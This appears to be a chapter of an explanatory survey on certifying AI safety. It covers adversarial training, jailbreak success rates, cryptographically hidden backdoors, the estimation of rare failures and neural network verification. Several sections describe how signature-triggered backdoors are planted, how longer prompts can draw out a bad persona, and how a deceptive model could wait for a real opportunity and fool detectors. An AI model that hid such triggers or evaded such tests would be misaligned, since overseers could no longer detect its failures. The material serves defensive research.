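Adversarial training needs an actual input to train on, and for the RSA-2048 model nobody can write one. Christiano's answer, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops, is to make the adversary's job easier. It only has to describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls the description a pseudo-input. An overseer, itself an AI system with human help, then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

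P(the description comes true in use) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it does).

If the factors have a one in 1,000 chance of appearing while M is in use, and M would then misbehave nine times in ten, the probability of both is 0.0009. That is far above a limit of one in a billion, so training would penalise M even though no one had seen it fail. Including the first probability also gives almost no weight to absurd descriptions, because the factors they describe are so unlikely to appear.

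The second probability is the difficult one because the overseer doesn't have the input and so can't run the model on it. Instead, the overseer has to work out what the model would do by examining its internals. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* says that success depends heavily on how good the tools for this are, and on whether a deceptive model could fool them. The scheme also relies on overseers that the same process has trained, so an early mistake could spread.

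Latent adversarial training is a practical method in a similar spirit. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers process to produce an answer. The attacker changes the activations directly instead of the text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses a targeted version. For each harmful request, an optimiser looks for a small change to the activations in several layers that makes the model most likely to give a particular harmful answer. The developer then trains the model to refuse even with that change in place. The attacker can therefore put the model into a state that leads to harm without knowing which words would produce that state.

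This was tested on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and compared with ordinary training to refuse harmful requests. The last column also includes attacks on the numbers that represent the input words.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
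| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for trigger words | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated search for a suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The method also needed little compute. On a slightly older model, it matched or beat a rival form of adversarial training on nearly every measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. It reduced Llama 3's general knowledge a little, lowering its score on a standard exam from 63.8% to 61.3%.

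The zeros in the table come from a limited set of prompts, so the rule of three applies to them. The automatic grader may have recorded some successes by mistake, which would make the true figures lower. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

They also tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Earlier work by Hubinger and others trained a model to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent attacks helped remove backdoors even when the developer did not know the trigger, and suggested that this solved the problem Hubinger's team had posed. The developer still needed a rough idea of the bad behaviour to aim at, so for M, the catastrophe would already have to be on the list.

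It is difficult to choose how far the attacker may change the model's activations during training. If the limit is too tight, some real input may push the activations further than any attack in training did. If it is too loose, the developer trains the model against states that no text could produce, which may make it less useful with no benefit. Under any limit, the attacker is an optimiser and can fail to find the worst change allowed.

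### Behaviour that no test reveals

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will stay hidden however much searches improve, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

One way to hide a backdoor in a model uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. A malicious trainer takes an ordinary model and makes it check each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the model does what the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient procedure can do. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs therefore cannot tell the models apart.

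More testing alone doesn't help. If the trigger were a random string of 128 bits, a billion billion guesses would have about one chance in 300 billion billion of hitting it. A very small bound on M's failure rate under any ordinary distribution of requests would be correct, but it would be useless against anyone who knows the trigger and can set off the failure at will.

For certain simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from testers who could read the whole model and its training data. The malicious trainer used the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampered only with the algorithm's random numbers.

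The theorem concerns a trainer who plants the backdoor on purpose. It does not show that ordinary training would produce one by accident, and there is no obvious reason a random process would build a signature check. For a company that trains M itself, the result therefore matters mainly if an employee or an intruder could tamper with the training. The first construction also hides the backdoor only from testers who look at inputs and outputs, so someone reading the code might spot the added check. Finally, the result depends on cryptographic assumptions that are widely trusted but unproved.

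In most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models, an attacker puts poisoned examples into the training data and the model learns the trigger from them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these from cryptographic backdoors in its title. The backdoors in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments were not cryptographic either, so the experiments' success doesn't contradict the theorem.

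It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, an idea Goldwasser and others took up in 2025. Suppose a program is meant to compute a linear function f of whole numbers modulo some large number. To get f(x), a user can pick a random r, ask the program for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second from the first. Each input is random on its own, so even if x is a trigger, the program will almost never receive it. If the program is wrong on one input in a million, the user's answer is wrong at most about twice in a million, whatever x is. This works because the right answers obey a known equation, which is not true of a task like bridge design, where no such equation relates the right design for one bridge to the right design for another.

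### Making a behaviour rarer

Training usually makes a bad behaviour less likely without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that, within its mathematical framework, if a model has any positive probability of showing a behaviour, however small, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. The badly behaved writer starts with very little weight, but each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which of them is writing, and the model shifts weight between them accordingly. An attacker therefore supplies sentences that the badly behaved writer would be more likely to produce.

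If the badly behaved writer starts with odds of one in a billion, and each well-chosen sentence from an attacker doubles them, the odds are about even after 30 sentences, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If further training cuts the starting odds to one in a trillion, the model becomes a thousand times safer under the ordinary distribution of requests, but the attacker needs only ten more sentences, or 40 in total, to reach even odds.

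Real jailbreaks often work by coaxing a model into playing a malicious character, and Wolf and colleagues took this as large-scale support for their theory. It is less certain that real models fit the framework. The bad behaviour must come from a distinct component that the prompt can bring forward, and a model that gives a harmful sentence a tiny probability may not have such a component. The model must also keep giving that component more weight, roughly as the theory describes, as the prompt supplies more evidence for it. Training might instead have taught the model to treat such a prompt with more suspicion. The theorem also covers only the model itself, without safeguards such as prompt filters or account bans.

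If prompt length is limited, making a behaviour rarer does reduce the worst an attacker can achieve. If M accepted no more than 20 sentences, the attacker in the example could raise the odds from one in a billion to only about one in 1,000, and from one in a trillion to about one in a million. To rely on these figures, though, a developer would have to show that no sentence can more than double the odds. This would take a proof, because testers cannot try every possible sentence.

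## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A test that records only whether M passed doesn't show how likely M was to fail. Two requests can both get harmless answers even though one had a 5% chance of a harmful answer and the other had almost none. A developer who measures those chances can estimate the risk of failures that never happened in testing, perhaps without the three billion clean tests needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion.

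### The risk behind a harmless answer

Language models usually choose each word at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same request can get different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a request produces a particular unwanted behaviour that request's elicitation probability.

Many requests have a low but nonzero elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, open, safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times using random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%.

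### Extending the trend

As a service receives more requests, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that this rise follows a regular trend, so a developer can measure it in a small test and extrapolate to larger numbers of requests.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a billion has a score of about −3.0, one in a thousand has −1.9, and one half has 0.4. The score can take any value, so extending a straight line never produces a probability above 1.

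Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score higher than ψ. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to them, where a is negative. Among n requests, the highest score should be close to the level that only one request in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a,

which they convert back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests M on 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. The highest score then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in requests.

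| Number of requests | Highest score expected | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

If the developer asked each of the 1,000 test requests once, the chance of seeing any harmful answer would be about one in 1,000. Yet the forecast is that the worst of a million requests will produce a harmful answer about one time in five.

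The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random numbers. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three types of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way. They argue for this by analogy with the regular improvement of models during training, and they check the forecasts, but they do not prove the assumption.

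The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They compared the method with one they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

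| | Tail forecast | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The tail forecast came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of 3,000 or more. A safety case would have to allow for those misses, especially the forecasts that were too low. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 requests cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

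The method did better in an experiment on misaligned behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of different standing instructions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

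These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean forecasting for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model.

### Making a failure common on purpose

The fixed sentence was a stand-in, because a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. A developer might need tens of thousands of answers to every request to find the true elicitation probability by repeated sampling. Importance sampling needs fewer. The developer samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the change.

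Suppose one request in a million makes M fail. The developer builds a sampler that produces the failing requests 10,000 times as often, so that one draw in 100 fails. In 10,000 draws, the developer sees about 100 failures and counts each as 1/10,000 of a failure to correct for the oversampling. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. With 10,000 ordinary draws, the developer would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

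In general, if p(x) is the true probability of x and q(x) its probability under the sampler,

P(failure) = the average of C(M(x)) × p(x)/q(x), for x drawn from q.

This is correct on average for any q that can produce every failing x. But if q rarely produces some kind of failure, most estimates will miss it.

Angell and colleagues apply the method to a model's answers. They add a vector to the model's activations to make it more likely to comply, and sample answers from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

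They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was five in a trillion. For a version that asked about ways to "belittle" someone, it was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. The lower figure is too small to check by repeated sampling, but the difference shows that testing one wording may not reveal how a model handles a topic.

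Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The split appears to have been random, so most requests would have had rewordings in both groups. This is an easier test than forecasting the worst case on new topics.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) objects that importance sampling causes many failures during evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Researchers can delete the text that an unsafe version of a chatbot produces, but they would need to run an unsafe version of M with a purchasing account in a convincing simulation, and the estimate would then apply only to the simulation.

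### When the request is what is rare

M may give the same answer every time to a request like x*, even though such requests are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their task, low-probability estimation, is to estimate P(C(M(x)) = 1) for a model M, a detector C and inputs x drawn from a precisely stated distribution D, when this probability is too small to measure by sampling.

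Wu and Hilton used transformers, the usual kind of language model, with only one, two or four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was one particular token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs.

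Researchers tried two forms of importance sampling. One treats each input position separately and samples a token more often the more it raises the model's score for the target output. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Treating positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

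Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which does not require finding a failing input. Their main version records the model's last internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations, and counts how many would produce the target. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses it to calculate how often the gap would close.

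Importance sampling won. The recombining method came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

Despite this result, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if a search can find failures. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. But the hashes behave as if they were random, so we can estimate the probability of getting that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, whereas training it to lower an activation-based estimate would be a new kind of safeguard.

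### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried another approach on the same small models. Instead of waiting for a one-in-a-billion event, they break it into a series of likelier steps and multiply the probabilities:

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level).

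A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The procedure starts with a population of typical activations and scores each by how close the model is to choosing the target token. It discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest, makes small random changes to the copies and raises the score needed to survive the next round. A thousand activations might get through nine rounds with tens of thousands of small changes, whereas plain sampling would need billions of runs.

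Because the search moves through activations rather than text, it can reach states that no input would produce. It also needs a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu fitted one with heavier tails than a bell curve, and they traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in those tails.

The ranking of the methods depended on how Wu and Hilton scored errors. Suppose method A is exactly right half the time and ten times too low otherwise, while method B is always ten times too high. If the penalty is the squared error in powers of ten, A averages 0.5 and B averages 1, so A ranks higher. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. Under this loss, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. B then ranks higher, because it averages 1.4 and A averages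 about 3.3.

Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombining method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombining method did best, because it usually overestimates. Overestimating is the better error for a safety case about catastrophes, but rarely being too low does not make a method accurate, since the same would be true of a method whose estimate was always one in ten.

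Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had handled this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer estimating the probability of a real catastrophe can't do this, because the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu describe their own estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and nobody has shown that their method works on models as large as today's.

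### Calculating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center wants to go further and deduce the probability of a failure from the structure of the network. In its example, the detector C flags an action only if the action is "too large" in 20 directions at once. A developer looks inside M and finds, for each direction, a feature that would cause this. If each feature is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is

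(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

No amount of sampling could measure that. But the figure depends on the features being independent. Suppose that when one feature is active, each of the other 19 has a 50% chance of being active too. The probability becomes 0.01 × 0.5¹⁹, or about two in 100 million, although each feature is still active only 1% of the time.

A rarer connection can distort the estimate as much and be harder to find. Suppose one request in a trillion concerns a project that activates all 20 features, and the features are otherwise independent. The true probability is then at least 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times the estimate. In ordinary data, any two of the features would be active together about one time in 10,000, which exceeds the rate predicted by independence by only one part in 100 million.

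The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how a calculation can overlook such a connection. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, which gives "yes" half the time. The second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. But an estimate that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

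In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set itself a standard for calculations of this kind, the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* states roughly that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that type there is an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than its list of weights. Given the explanation and about as much computing time as N runs of the network, the estimator should have an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples. It must also be "mechanistic", which means that its answer follows from the network's structure and does not depend on assuming that the inputs it has checked are typical.

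The principle is a conjecture, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The explanation need not make sense to a person. The full version requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, to keep the explanation from simply giving the answer.

An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not be good enough for rare failures. With a failure probability of 10⁻¹² and a million samples, the typical sampling error is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the probability itself. An estimator that always answered zero would have a smaller error, 10⁻¹². The Alignment Research Center expects that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. How useful the principle is for a safety case depends on whether that expectation is correct.

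Its clearest success so far came in May 2026, with Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The paper studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. The weights were random and the inputs followed a bell curve. The method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as means, variances and higher-order measures of how values vary together, and works out how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

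They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the method can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. When they had eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

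The new method did especially well on rare events, where an event is an output above a threshold. It used about as much computing as drawing 5,695 samples. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the event's probability falls below about one in 5,700. At probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, the new method's error was still under 30%.

These guarantees apply to networks with random weights, but a deployed network would be trained, and training gives the weights structure that the method does not account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the results were slightly worse than with ordinary training, and they suggest that this structure may be why. They propose treating a trained network as part structure and part randomness, but have not yet worked out how.

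### What the estimates depend on

Every one of these methods estimates a probability under a stated distribution of inputs, and nobody knows the right distribution for a general assistant. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input M could receive in use, but those probabilities would be tiny. If the inputs were random strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular request would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. An estimator would have to distinguish that from zero, and also distinguish a plausible dangerous request from dangerous gibberish.

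The Alignment Research Center suggests using the distribution of attacks that testers, whether people or AI systems, would write. A developer could estimate how likely the testers are to find a catastrophe, even if they never have. This gives more weight to realistic attacks, but it still leaves out any input the testers could not have written, such as one containing the secret factors of RSA-2048.

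A developer also needs a catastrophe detector that works. The centre's starting proposal is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action, with extra time and the ability to question M and run experiments. A detector that recognised only one catastrophe in 1,000 would make the estimate 1,000 times too low, which might be tolerable when comparing two models. If M could find catastrophic actions that the detector never recognises, the estimate would be zero however dangerous M was. False alarms would also hide a true catastrophe rate of one in a trillion if the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in a billion.

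Finally, these estimates are reliable only if the tail behaves the same way outside the data as inside it. Jones and colleagues' line assumes that the next million requests continue the trend of the first thousand. Recombining activations assumes that parts that are uncorrelated in ordinary use are independent in extreme cases. A hidden trigger breaks both assumptions. Every request without the trigger might have an elicitation probability near zero, and the one request with it a probability near one, with no intermediate values from which to extrapolate.

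### Catching deliberate failure with a rough estimate

The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, because some versions of the task are as hard as the hardest known problems in computer science. But it argues that a developer may not need accuracy. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a well-meaning system would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive system would take one whenever it believed it could succeed, and it would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity.

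Suppose a well-meaning M has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of taking a catastrophic action in a test, while a deceptive M has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of taking one by mistake. Estimates that were wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish the two, because the estimate would be at most 10⁻²⁴ for the well-meaning M and at least 10⁻¹⁶ for the deceptive one.

This is a good argument for building rough estimators, but their errors may be much larger than a factor of a million. In the example with 20 features, one rare connection made the estimate wrong by a factor of 10²⁸. A decision to cause harm is this kind of connection, because it would activate everything needed for the harmful action at once. An estimator that assumed independence would therefore make its largest errors on the kind of system it was meant to detect.

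The centre answers that information about the decision must exist somewhere, because training produced it. It compares M to a system that causes a catastrophe whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle. For random puzzles with 100 clauses, each ruling out one in eight possible solutions, the average share of inputs that solve the puzzle is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about two in a million. That would be a bad estimate if someone had picked the puzzle because it has many solutions, but anyone who watched them pick it would know. The centre therefore hopes to build up an explanation of M during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. So far it has reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained.

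Even a successful version would miss a deceptive system that never made a mistake on the tested distribution, such as one waiting for an event that testers cannot fake. It would also provide little information about catastrophes that M causes by accident. So a low estimate would be only a weak reason to go ahead with a deployment, although a high one would be a strong reason to stop it.

Developers could test the argument directly by training pairs of models that differ only in that one has a hidden tendency to cause harm, then asking a separate team to identify the dangerous ones from the estimates alone. None of the experiments described here did this. The networks with proven guarantees had random weights, and the rare events in the small transformers were harmless tokens.

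## Proving that a network behaves on every input

A proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated set S, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Unlike an estimate of rare failures, it therefore doesn't depend on how often each input turns up. The proof is a calculation on the network's weights which shows that no input in S can produce an output beyond a given limit.

### A network small enough to check by hand

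Take a network with one input, x, and two units. Each unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(−x + 0.5).

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and an output above 2 would be dangerous. Testing a million values of x would find no output above 1.5, but it would skip all the values between those tested.

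Interval bounds cover all the inputs at once. If x is between −1 and 1, then x + 0.5 is between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1.5, and so does the second. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 3.

This calculation is sound, meaning that y can never fall outside the range it gives. But it is also loose, because the true range is 1 to 1.5. For y to reach 3, one unit would need x = 1 while the other needed x = −1, and the calculation ignores that both units receive the same x. An upper bound of 3 doesn't show whether the network is safe.

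Splitting the domain at −0.5 and 0.5 settles the matter.

| Values of x | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Exactly 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |

The three pieces cover the whole domain and none allows an output above 2, so y ≤ 2 for every x.

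Proving tighter bounds takes more pieces. Cutting the middle piece into k equal parts proves that y lies between 1 − 1/k and 1 + 1/k, so it takes 100 parts to prove that y never falls below 0.99. This is easy with one input, but cutting each of ten inputs into 100 parts makes 10²⁰ boxes. A verifier can instead split on the units, since each ReLU is either on or off. The network is linear once the state of every unit is fixed, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

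It is often better to keep track of x. When a ReLU's input z is between −0.5 and 1.5, its output never rises above the straight line 0.75(z + 0.5) and never falls below the line z. Using the upper line for both units gives

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) + 0.75(−x + 1) = 1.5,

because x cancels out. The lower line gives y ≥ (x + 0.5) + (−x + 0.5) = 1. Together they give the exact range without any splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function build up from layer to layer. The best tools therefore calculate linear bounds first and split only where those are too loose, a method called branch and bound.

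### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied case splitting to a real design problem in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than two gigabytes that gave the best turn for each situation, and they were considering replacing it with 45 small networks that took up less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs, such as the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. It scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

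Earlier work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had never failed, the rule of three would only have put its failure rate below about two in a million. Checking every combination of on/off states for 300 ReLUs was also infeasible, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects the mismatch. It considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only if the same ReLU has needed correction five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs into these cases, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

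Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant, slow aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks in four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. After 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample to one property, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

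A further property was false for 35 networks, but their behaviour was later judged acceptable. The mistake was in the property, even though it involved only a few numbers and the team knew the system well.

The same paper proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It does this by turning a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. In these puzzles, each clause has three terms, and at least one of them must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause becomes

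1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The total over n clauses reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a way to do that. The result concerns the hardest networks, though, and the ones that engineers want to verify may be much easier.

### What the tools can handle now

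Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network on the 41 networks where it proved the property about distant aircraft.

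The table gives results for some of the other problems. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Slightly changing some or all pixels doesn't change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Image generator joined to a second network that judges the image | 0.5 to 68 million | The car in the image appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
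| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Slightly changing the pixels doesn't change the label | 177 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slightly changing the pixels doesn't change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but only 61.5% of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The organisers had also made the transformer benchmark harder by removing the properties that a simple method could prove.

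Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark's makers had left out nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get a perfect score. ACT's result is therefore weak evidence that it can verify transformers.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) put the practical limit of verification at roughly ten million parameters. The VGGNet16 result is for a much larger network, but today's large language models are still too large to verify.

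Researchers have made a start on small language models such as GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, say they know of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. They bounded the effect of slightly changing the numbers that represent the input words. They mostly considered changes of only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. The end-to-end bounds are also less certain than a full proof because they rely on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers doubled for safety. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified only 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%.

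Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Developers trained one image classifier in the competition to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66% would keep the correct label under any such change. For a version trained to withstand changes four times as large, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

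The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its creators wrote it in two months using Anthropic's Claude. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is harder to check. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can verify.

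Even a correct proof may not describe the network that people run. Most verification tools treat weights and activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse the actual program code, and found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle. The survey of backdoors adds that the compiler, the program that prepares a network to run on particular hardware, could be malicious and insert a backdoor after the proof was complete.

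### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it doesn't look inside them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify an image, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability of at least p on noisy copies of the image, then no change smaller than

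R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can make a different label win. R is the certified radius. It measures the straight-line distance between two images, treating each as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the probability below it.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the winning label's probability can fall. At worst, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is about 1.16 when p = 0.99 and about 0.64 when p = 0.9.

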